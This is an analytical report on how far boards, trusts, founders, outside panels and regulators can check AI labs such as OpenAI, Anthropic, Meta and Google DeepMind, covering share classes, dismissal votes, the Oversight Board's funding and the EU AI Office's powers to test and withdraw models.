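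The committee gained an expert of its own on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined it and the Foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would also be a non-voting observer on the company's board. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models could threaten the people who make them.

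In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 4 per cent risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the next year and a 15 per cent risk in the next three years, and stresses that these estimates are subjective. He expects that AI systems may soon do AI research without human help, which could speed up progress enormously, while developers still train their systems to seek as much reward as they can get. He does not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk a lot "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", including by slowing development where necessary. He also says that joining does not mean he endorses OpenAI's practices, and asks the public to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

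In Aghion and Tirole's model, one such member could make a difference. In the earlier illustration, if an expert raised the share of decisions that the board understood from one in five to two in five, the board would get its own way in 40 per cent of cases instead of 20, and management in 54 per cent instead of 72. Someone who trusts management's judgment less also has more reason to check it. Christiano knows the field, but he still needs the company to show him its latest test results.

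He has one vote, but he could also resign. If he left and said publicly that the committee had approved a dangerous model, staff, journalists and two attorneys general would take notice, and OpenAI's managers presumably know this. He can use this threat only once, and resigning would deprive the committee of the member best able to question the test results.

Christiano's appointment may also have been meant to satisfy the attorneys general. Delaware wanted at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring, and Christiano's arrival met that condition seven weeks early. California's narrower condition calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed in October 2025. California may not have meant "current" so strictly, but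 read literally, the condition requires one of the seven shared directors to leave the company's board. That would have separated the two boards more than adding a new member did.

### Would the attorneys general rescue the committee?

In 2023 the board had nobody outside OpenAI to turn to. The two states now have a signed list of promises, and Not For Private Gain quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, as saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". In principle the states could act against managers who defied the committee. They could also act against the Foundation's directors if, for commercial reasons, they failed to halt a dangerous release, or if they kept company directors who undermined the mission. That would put pressure on the Foundation to use its powers, whereas nobody put such pressure on the old board.

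A court order would help most with a disputed release. It raises $c$, the cost of punishment in the inequality from Feaver's theory, because an executive who knowingly defies a judge risks fines or jail, and a job offer from Microsoft wouldn't protect them from either. But the order might come too late, because a company can put a model online in an afternoon, and a judge needs at least some hours and a lawyer with evidence. The attorneys general would have time to act if the committee told them of its objection before the launch date, but the agreement doesn't require the committee to tell them.

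California and Delaware could have done much less about the events of November 2023. Both states already had authority over charities, but no attorney general could have made 700 people keep working for a board they disliked. California's 21-day notice requirement might not apply to a repeat, because the nonprofit's directors gave way that week by resigning and accepting successors, and a change in the nonprofit's own board does not trigger the notice. Delaware's broader wording might cover such a change.

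It is also uncertain how far the states would go. Not For Private Gain considers their legal reach narrower than before, since they supervise charities and the charity now has less control over the business, but it expects more oversight in practice because of the regular meetings and specific terms. California also has reasons for restraint. Its agreement opens with praise for the thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of economic impact that OpenAI brings the state each year, and it requires notice before OpenAI moves its headquarters elsewhere. A state that wants to keep a company faces a milder form of the old board's problem, because a severe punishment would also hurt the state.

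### Changing the terms before a share listing

By August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor and co-author of a study of directors who guard a company's mission against its investors, thinks this could put the 2025 terms at risk. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. He believes the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the old board was in 2023, which would worry an investor. Fried thinks the Foundation has too much control, while Weissman thinks it has too little. They can both be right, because the Foundation's formal authority is large enough to lower the share price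 even if it could not enforce an order.

OpenAI has tried before to loosen the nonprofit's control, with its December 2024 plan. The attorneys general got most of that plan reversed over many months, so they know the subject and have shown some ability to persist through a long negotiation. If they agreed to weaken the current terms, they would also have to explain the change to voters a year or so after presenting those terms as a victory for public safety. But OpenAI got a good part of what it wanted in 2025, because the nonprofit gave up direct management of the business.

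Some changes to these powers would not need California's consent. Under the agreement, the Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before surrendering its exclusive power over directors, but the state has no veto. To stop the change, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the Foundation was betraying its charitable purpose. The Foundation and the company can also amend the contract between them that gives the committee its approval right, as long as they promptly send California any material amendment and give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.

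OpenAI's nonprofit Foundation signed the agreement with California, so any request to weaken the terms would have to come from the Foundation. Most of the directors who would decide whether to make that request also sit on the board of the company, which wants to sell its shares.

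## Can Anthropic's trust overrule its founders and staff?

Most of Anthropic's directors are chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees. The trustees are not directors themselves and have no financial stake in the company.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman drafted the trust's 2023 design as Anthropic's outside lawyers and explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a purpose trust, so the trustees serve a stated aim instead of a list of beneficiaries. They share the company's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees could at first elect one of five directors, later two and eventually three. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and did not expect trustees to interfere in ordinary business. It wanted them for extreme events, for instance to ensure that executives had reason to check a future model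 for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

The trustees may ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse in order to protect customers' secrets, or when the burden of meeting a request would far outweigh its value to the trust. This right is fairly strong, but using it still depends on trustees with other jobs knowing what to ask for.

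Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. Trustees now choose their own successors, for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. By October 2026, the only original trustee left was the chair, Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, another of the original five, joined OpenAI's safety committee in September. Lichtenberg lists Shah's colleagues as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, had already left.

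Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. If so, Aghion and Tirole's model suggests the trust will defer to management on most technical questions, because a principal who can't judge a proposal usually accepts it.

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic (2026) completed its sale of shares to the public on 20 November, at $83 each. The company now has five classes of common stock.

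| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which fills the other three board seats | No |
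| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, but the trust chooses four directors in a separate election. The founders cannot use their votes to remove those directors, and the trust has no say over the other three. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) adds that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the stock and Google 13.4 per cent, but neither has a general vote.

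The founders had no extra voting power before the listing. In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve giving it to them, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of his or her equity. They will keep control after doing so, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1 per cent however much stock they donate or the company issues.

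If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote that share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

### If the trustees wanted a new chief executive

If the trustees wanted to remove Dario Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive, they would have to act through the directors. This is because the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

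In early October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the board had seven seats and six directors. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, held the common shareholders' seats, and Yasmin Razavi held the preferred shareholders' seat. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Since the listing, the founders' share has determined who fills the other three seats.

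With six directors, a vote to dismiss Amodei could tie three to three, and a tied motion fails. The October charter let the chief executive break ties except when he had a conflict of interest, as he plainly would here. Losing the casting vote would not hurt him, because a tie would be enough to defeat the trustees' side. On a question where he had no such conflict, such as whether to delay a model, he could break the tie himself.

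The conflict might keep Dario Amodei out of the meeting, leaving the trust's three directors and two opponents. But under Delaware's default rule, a board of seven needs four directors present to make a decision. Unless Anthropic's bylaws set a lower number, Daniela Amodei and Razavi could prevent the vote by staying away.

With a fourth director, the trust's appointees could hold a meeting by themselves and outvote everyone else, so the vacancy benefits the chief executive most. The trustees may have good reasons for taking their time, since directors without conflicts of interest are hard to find in this industry. Still, Narasimhan joined in April and Kreps left in May, so the trust can have had four directors for at most about seven weeks before October. If the empty seat is the one that needs additional approval, whoever gives that approval could prolong the vacancy.

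Older versions of the charter would have made dismissal even harder. They required approval from either 61 per cent of the directors or the investors' director for certain matters, which Anthropic listed in a secret agreement. On a seven-member board, 61 per cent means five people, one more than the trust can appoint. loops found that the charter no longer contained this rule in October.

The trust's directors would also have to agree with the trustees. They owe their legal duties to Anthropic, and people with their reputations would presumably ask for evidence before removing the head of a company worth about $1.5 trillion. The trustees can replace a director who refuses. When Ilya Sutskever changed sides on OpenAI's old board, nobody above the board could replace him with someone firmer. But new directors take time to find, and their arrival would warn Dario Amodei. Appointing a new trustee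 could warn him too. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trustees must give advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on that committee.

### How many votes does it take to change the trust?

If Amodei were dismissed, his allies could try to weaken the trust's powers. Published accounts disagree about the votes they would need, mainly because the rules have changed several times.

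Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the 2023 arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees, as a "failsafe" against them. The lawyers wanted the required supermajority to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

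Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a partly automated reference page, takes its figures from the old charter. Changing the trust at first required 75 per cent of the voting power, rising to 85 per cent a year after the trust's powers had fully phased in. The page also records an alternative for that later period, which required 75 per cent of the voting common stock held by the founders. The 75 and 85 per cent thresholds for voting power applied at different times, so they don't conflict, and the founders already had a special part in changing the trust before Class F was created.

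By October 2026 the charter had no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Anthropic could turn the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the trustees' consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops presumes that the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published, still contained a way to dissolve the trust.

Mowshowitz reads the rules that came with the listing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees' power to do this must come from Class E. Anthropic describes the scope of Class E on the prospectus's cover as "certain limited matters", Popular AI as "specified protections", and Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, as a few narrow matters. None of these descriptions mentions the trust, but if Mowshowitz is right, changing the trust's powers must be one of the matters. Class E does not let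 employees choose directors, because the trust and the general vote fill all seven seats, and it gives them no routine vote on the company's business. None of the four accounts makes clear what proportion of employees would have to side with the founders.

The founders' 50.1 per cent also affects any threshold that counts general votes. If a change needs a share $q$ of them, the founders need this fraction of the Class A votes:

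$$\frac{q - 0.501}{0.499}.$$

To reach the old threshold of 85 per cent, the founders would need the votes of about 70 per cent of Class A shares, some of which they own themselves. Outside investors could not reach even half without the founders, even if an activist fund bought every Class A share on the market. The listing has therefore made the trust safer from investors, who were the original concern, but left it exposed to the people who run the company.

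### What the founders, staff and investors could do

A dismissed Amodei would probably remain a director, because the founders fill his seat. To control how the founders' share is voted, he would need the support of three of the other six founders, presumably including his sister. If the founders had no majority, the share would follow the Class A vote, so ordinary investors, whose votes normally change nothing, would decide the outcome. Trustees who hoped to win should therefore talk to the other founders first.

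The founders could also leave in protest, but if leaving Anthropic meant leaving their joint company too, the departure of five of them would end the Class F share after 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. The founders therefore have good reason to stay and oppose the trust, since leaving would mean losing what Hirschman calls "voice".

Anthropic's staff could threaten to resign together, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Google, which runs a rival lab, could offer them jobs, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff, although hiring them all away would damage Google's own stake in Anthropic. OpenAI's employees had to guess how Altman's removal would affect a planned share sale. With public trading, Anthropic's employees would see their share price fall within minutes of the announcement if investors disliked it.

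Employees who hold Class E shares might not need to resign en masse, because they can vote against the trust without giving up anything or waiting for a colleague to act first. This would be the most dangerous form of resistance for the trustees, because a vote to strip them of their powers would be lawful and its effects would last beyond the dispute.

A shareholders' vote would be slower, however, than the staff revolt at OpenAI. A listed company usually needs weeks to call a vote, while OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back in five days without one. Trustees who had a successor ready could use those weeks to explain their reasons. Vonk's summary gives employees ordinary shares as well as Class E, so most of them would weigh the trustees' reasons against a good deal of money. Those who joined because they feared dangerous AI might support the trustees anyway. Because the founders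 would need employees' support, the trust could survive if enough employees withheld it.

Investors would have less leverage. They could sell their shares, and suppliers such as Google have contractual rights over financing and computing power, though Zinner cautions that these rights don't show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic. Investors might also sue, since the 2023 agreement let the company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough, go to court to enforce the trust's terms. A judge would presumably ask whether the trustees had pursued the trust's purpose, and replacing a chief executive they considered reckless would be easy to defend on that ground.

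### Ben & Jerry's and the case for a kill switch

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think the possibility of abolishing the trust is the best part of its design, though the trust's critics usually consider that possibility a defect. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which Gioino describes, they study what they call mission guardians, people with power to override investors for the sake of a company's purpose. They know of only three businesses that have installed them: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

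When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would appoint its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever and the board kept their disagreements private for two decades. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Opponents organised boycotts, and several American states sold Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion. Unilever's shares fell 8 per cent in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months.

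In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territory it controls. It later separated off its ice-cream business so that the directors could never again impose costs on it. Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They say the same of OpenAI's old board, which had to take Altman back within five days and lost the directors who cared most about safety. Several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers left afterwards, some to start competing companies.

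Fried thinks Anthropic avoids this because a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove its directors. Trustees will not push too far "because they don't want to be thrown out". Moderate trustees can then steer the company slightly in their preferred direction without provoking a fight they would lose. He also expects the trust to slow some decisions even when everything works, since management has to win over one more group before it can act. He concedes that the arrangement is untested and would want to see it work for ten or fifteen years.

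The damage to Unilever's investors is the weaker evidence. Unilever sold hundreds of other products and warned of rising costs in the same week as the boycott, so the ice-cream dispute can't account for all of the investors' losses. The Israeli licence is stronger evidence. The directors had the formal authority to protect the brand's mission, but Unilever controlled the business and could sign a contract that made their decision pointless. A kill switch would have spared Unilever some trouble, but the directors would still have lost, and sooner.

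The case for the switch therefore depends on what guardians do when they know it exists. Guardians who expect to lose a major dispute may settle for smaller demands they can win. Three companies are far too few to show whether this happens. Two of them lacked the switch, and the third has not yet had a serious public dispute.

### Does the clause leave the trust with any power?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* counters that stockholders can apparently overrule, alter or abolish the trust, that Anthropic has not disclosed the details, and that the company has never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders dislike. If trustees back down whenever they expect to be removed, as Fried hopes, outsiders see an independent body choosing a majority of the board, while the company operates much as it would have without the trust.

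Anthropic's reasons for creating the trust make this objection harder to answer. The company wanted trustees for extreme events, when the interests of the public and investors might be far apart, but investors would be most eager to remove the trustees in those cases. Trustees who give way under strong pressure may be useful for influencing the company on small questions, but Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust was not for those.

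But "powerless" is too strong a word for the trust under the rules at the time. A majority of stockholders could oppose the trustees and still fall short of the 75 or 85 per cent required. Under the later threshold of 85 per cent, anyone who held more than 15 per cent of the votes and supported the trustees could block the other stockholders. The trust also acts through directors, whose decisions take effect at once. If they appoint a new chief executive, that person may be hard to remove by the time stockholders have voted.

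Both arguments predate the listing and assumed that investors would be the ones able to strip the trust of its powers. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees now have that ability. Fried argued that guardians behave better when they answer to people who bear the cost of their decisions. Founders and employees do bear that cost, because they own a great deal of stock, but they are also the people the trust is supposed to check. If the trustees objected to a plan that the founders and most of the staff supported, the trust would fail the last of the five conditions, which is that the people a body oversees cannot strip it of its powers.

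The trust's position is much better when founders and staff disagree. If the founders wanted to launch a risky model, employees might side with the trustees, and Mowshowitz's summary identifies no lawful way for the company to remove the trust in that case. The trustees, some perhaps only months into the job, would have a few weeks to make their case to thousands of employees. They would do better if the staff already knew who they were and had heard them explain an earlier decision.

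## What happens when a founder or parent company holds the votes?

Anthropic's founders hold just over half of the general vote but cannot choose most of its directors. At three other companies that own large AI labs, the founders have enough votes to choose the directors.

| Lab | Who controls the votes | Share of votes | Share of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI lab | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | About 13% |
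| Google DeepMind, owned by Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% | Less than 11% |
| xAI, owned by SpaceX | Elon Musk | 85.1% before SpaceX's listing in June 2026 | About 42% |

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX each have a class of shares with ten votes per share, and the founders hold most of those shares. Musk held 93.6 per cent of SpaceX's ten-vote shares and 12.3 per cent of its one-vote shares, according to investingLive (2026). SpaceX, which Musk already controlled, bought xAI soon after the lab merged with the social network X. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) describes both deals. Zuckerberg's figures come from Railpen's *Pre-declaration* (2026), a pension investor's statement of how it would vote. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* gives the founders' ownership of Alphabet, and The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms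 Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) gives Musk's stake in SpaceX.

The listing will have slightly reduced Musk's percentage of the votes, because the public bought one-vote shares. This matters little because, according to SpaceX's prospectus, the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk could therefore lose his overall majority and still choose most of the directors.

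### What a controller can order

If Zuckerberg told Meta's engineers to hold back a model, they would have nobody to appeal to. The directors have the legal right to dismiss him as chief executive, but he has the votes to replace them. OpenAI's staff got their way in 2023 by sending a letter demanding that the directors resign. Meta's staff could send Zuckerberg a similar letter, but he could ignore it and keep his job. They could still leave. Most of the dozen people who founded xAI had left by the spring of 2026, which probably hurt its research but didn't weaken Musk's control.

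A founder convinced that a model was dangerous would therefore be better placed to stop it than OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees. The founder could also launch it against the advice of every safety researcher at the company. In terms of the five conditions, the controller commands the staff, can do without many of them and cannot be removed. The directors fail the last condition because the person they oversee chooses them.

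Other shareholders can object, but they cannot outvote a founder who controls most of the votes. In May 2026 a proposal to give all Meta shares equal votes received 26.5 per cent, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes must have been in favour. A proposal for oversight of how Meta uses data in AI received 10.2 per cent. At any normal turnout that is also a minority of the other votes, probably about 30 per cent. Equal voting would therefore shift power from Zuckerberg to investors who mostly did not want more oversight of AI, or at least not in that form. Boardroom Alpha records that Alphabet's shareholders also voted in June on a proposal on board oversight of AI, which failed along with the other nine shareholder proposals.

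### DeepMind's attempt to get out

DeepMind's founders saw this problem before most people in the industry, and when they sold their London lab to Google in 2014, they negotiated an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to a magazine report relayed by 9to5Google, the agreement gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind might create. A former employee told Business Insider in 2021 that the board never convened. Other accounts describe a single meeting, at SpaceX in 2015, but don't mention any decision.

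The founders then spent years trying to get DeepMind a separate legal structure. Under the plan Business Insider described, DeepMind would have become a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form without shareholders that charities often use. Alphabet would have kept paying for the research and received an exclusive licence to the results, provided it did not use them for weapons or surveillance. A review board would have included outsiders and executives from both companies.

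The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had told staff about the decision in April and said that a council of mostly senior Google executives would review the lab's work.

Money was probably a large part of the reason. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. Google was also putting DeepMind's research into its own products and had less and less reason to let the lab go. The founders could not outvote Alphabet, and they would have struggled to find another backer to cover such large losses. In 2023 Google merged the lab with its own AI research group, Google Brain, which made a later separation even harder.

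The plan might not have worked even if Google had agreed to it. Alphabet would have lost its votes but kept control of the money and the computers, along with a licence to the technology. Microsoft was in roughly that position at OpenAI in 2023, and within three days it could offer jobs to the whole staff. If an independent DeepMind had refused Google something important, its researchers might have moved to Google.

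Hassabis later came to think that taking part in Google's decisions protects safety better than a legal structure does. The ethics board achieved little, which gives his view some support. But this protection depends on the person in the position, who may leave it. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive in August 2026 to concentrate on science. In the same report, Koray Kavukcuoglu, another senior figure at the lab, called its plans for Google's Gemini models his primary focus.

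The terms of the 2014 sale seem to have lasted no better. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a July 2026 commentary, recounts the resignation of Alex Turner, who had tried to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons, and argues that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. The contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke that condition, whether it was renegotiated or whether it expired.

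### Panels that a company can close

Companies controlled by a founder or parent company often invite outsiders to review their work. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid reviewers for its health business, which was building Streams, an app that warns hospital staff when a patient's kidneys may be failing. The reviewers could question employees, commission audits and publish their findings each year, but they could not order the company to do anything.

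DeepMind had promised never to connect patients' data to Google accounts or services. In November 2018 it announced that the Streams team would move into Google, a change that reviewers of a health business would want to examine. Google instead closed the review panel, saying a structure designed for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global one.

Google tried again on 26 March 2019, when it announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council that was to meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of its AI work. Staff protested against one member, another resigned, and Google abolished the council on 4 April, before it had met.

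Both panels depended entirely on the company's continued interest. Neither had its own money or a contract that would have made closing it awkward. The reviewers at DeepMind Health met the condition of learning about problems, probably better than most boards do, but this didn't protect them from a reorganisation.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook (now Meta) faced widespread condemnation in 2018 over the misuse of users' data and its failures on hate speech, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. The company responded by creating a sturdier form of oversight, an outside board to rule on disputed posts. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) publicly committed the company to carrying out the board's rulings promptly.

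Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), members can tell Meta to allow or remove a post, and Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) give Meta seven days to act. Meta must also respond publicly within 60 days to the board's recommendations about its wider policies, but it can refuse them.

Meta had left up a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the board more recently ordered Facebook to take down deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and added nine recommendations, which Meta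 is free to reject.

Meta has upheld the Oversight Board's case rulings, according to a summary of the board's five-year report in Particle News' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years*. The figures for the board's recommendations are weaker evidence of compliance than they appear. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 per cent of 326 recommendations, but exploring feasibility commits a company to very little. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a figure of 74 per cent of 317, but that includes advice Meta says it was already following. An appendix Meta published for the second half of 2025 sorts 89 recommendations by progress: 21 were complete, 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term, and two had no further updates planned. It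 leaves out recommendations Meta had closed earlier, so it can't be used to calculate an overall rate either.

The board's power also depends on rules that Meta writes, because its main task is to decide whether Meta followed its own policies and values. In January 2025 Zuckerberg loosened the rules on hateful speech and ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States. The board responded in April with case rulings and 17 recommendations, as The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports. The board could not suspend the new rules while it considered them. Nearly a year later it concluded that Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, were not an effective substitute for the fact-checkers, according to CNET's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026).

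### Money that Meta cannot take back

Meta pays for the board through a trust and cannot take back its contributions. It put in $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million, which the trustees can spend only on the board, according to the Oversight Board. In 2024 it pledged at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Quartz (2026). Meta appoints the trustees, who may remove a board member for misconduct but not for a decision about content. Meta cannot amend the charter alone, because any change also needs a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board.

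The protection does not cover money Meta has yet to give, and the bylaws let Meta decide on future funding after reading the trust's annual reports. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites sources who say Meta has cut the budget significantly, has told members it may stop paying after 2028, and has been referring fewer cases. In May 2026 Meta added money to keep the board running through 2028, and Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, thanked the company for renewing its promise to refer difficult cases. heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* gives the sum as $13 million, less than half of the annual minimum from 2024.

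Meta can't punish the Oversight Board for last year's rulings, but it can let the board's funding run out. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, therefore has good reason to sound grateful to Meta. Members probably consider the next grant when deciding how hard to press the company, though their published criticism of it has stayed fairly sharp.

### Would the same design stop a model?

Meta seems to have obeyed the Oversight Board's rulings on posts because each concerned something small, the board had its money in advance, and Meta had promised in public to obey. The board's record offers no direct evidence of how much each of these would help against a major model release, because it has never ruled on anything worth that much to Meta.

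The low stakes of the board's decisions would be the hardest feature to reproduce at an AI lab. By the time of the $150 million commitment, users had sent the board more than a million appeals and it had issued 25 binding decisions. To obey one, Meta has to remove or restore a post, along with any copies if Meta judges that feasible. In the inequality from Feaver's theory, Meta's gain from defiance, $g$, is close to zero, so even mild embarrassment is enough to make it comply. A lab that defied an order about a flagship model may gain billions of dollars and a lead over rivals. The embarrassment of breaking a promise would also be greater, but probably not by nearly as much.

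In May 2021, in its one ruling of real political weight, the board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. But it objected to the suspension having no end date and gave the company six months to set a proper penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. Facebook's compliance is somewhat encouraging, but the company had asked for the ruling, and the board let it choose the new penalty.

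A panel can rule on a narrow question even when the stakes are large. It might decide only whether a model has passed the tests the company published, and if it failed, anyone could see whether the company released it anyway. But Meta's overhaul in 2025 suggests that a controller could get around this by changing the tests. A panel would need a rule that new tests apply only to later models.

A panel on models would need a rule that no model is released until the panel has agreed. Meta's interim decisions stand while the Oversight Board deliberates, and even an expedited case can take 30 days. That delay is tolerable for most posts, since Meta can take them down later, but the same arrangement would be useless for a model whose weights anyone can download, as people have been able to do with several of Meta's. The panel would also need a firmer right to information than the Oversight Board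 has, because Meta can refuse the Board's requests on grounds that include privacy, safety and legal privilege.

Advance funding would be the easiest part to copy, and an AI lab could afford it. The money would have to pay for people who can test models and the computers they need, which cost far more than reading case files. It would also have to last well beyond the first launch the panel might block, or the controller could wait for it to run out.

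None of this can happen unless the controller agrees. Zuckerberg gave up control over individual posts when Facebook badly needed the public's trust and deciding what to do about those posts had brought him mostly criticism. A founder might accept a panel on model releases in similar circumstances, such as after a serious accident, but seems unlikely to accept one in an ordinary year with a rival about to launch.

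## What can regulators compel a lab to do?

A statute applies to a lab even if the founder who controls its votes objects, whereas that founder can refuse to create an outside panel or let its funding run out. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from AI labs, examine their models, fine them and order them to take models off the European market. Laws in California and New York mostly require labs to publish and report information. The British and American governments run institutes that test models with the labs' permission.

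| Authority | Information | Inspection | Largest fine | Stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and interview staff | Can test models, with access to code and weights | 3% of last year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can tell a lab to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| California (SB 53) | Safety plans, reports on new models, incident reports | No power to test models | $1 million per violation | None |
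| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Safety plans, incident reports | No power to test models | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | What labs agree to share | By agreement | None | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | What labs agree to share | By agreement | None | None |

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the office can use in turn. It can ask for documents. If those are insufficient, or if its scientific panel issues a warning, it can test the model. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the lab to fix the problem or, in an extreme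 case, withdraw the model.

The testing power is broad. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can appoint independent experts and ask for source code. A procedural regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), extends this to the model's weights, the computers that host it and any access the lab's own employees have. The Commission can also make the lab switch off logging of what the testers do, so the lab can't work out which weaknesses they are looking for. A lab's directors normally have no such access.

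Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a lab restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the lab's own engineers have to carry out the request. If they don't, the penalty under Article 101 is a fine, with the same upper limit as for any other breach of the rules on these models.

In an emergency, the Commission can order a lab to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It has been able to do this since the procedural regulation entered into force, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates to 10 August. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, the lab has broken the law. Fining a lab takes much longer. The lab gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the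 fine.

According to the European Parliament, a 2026 amendment will also give the office all the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Under EU product law, those powers include unannounced on-site inspections.

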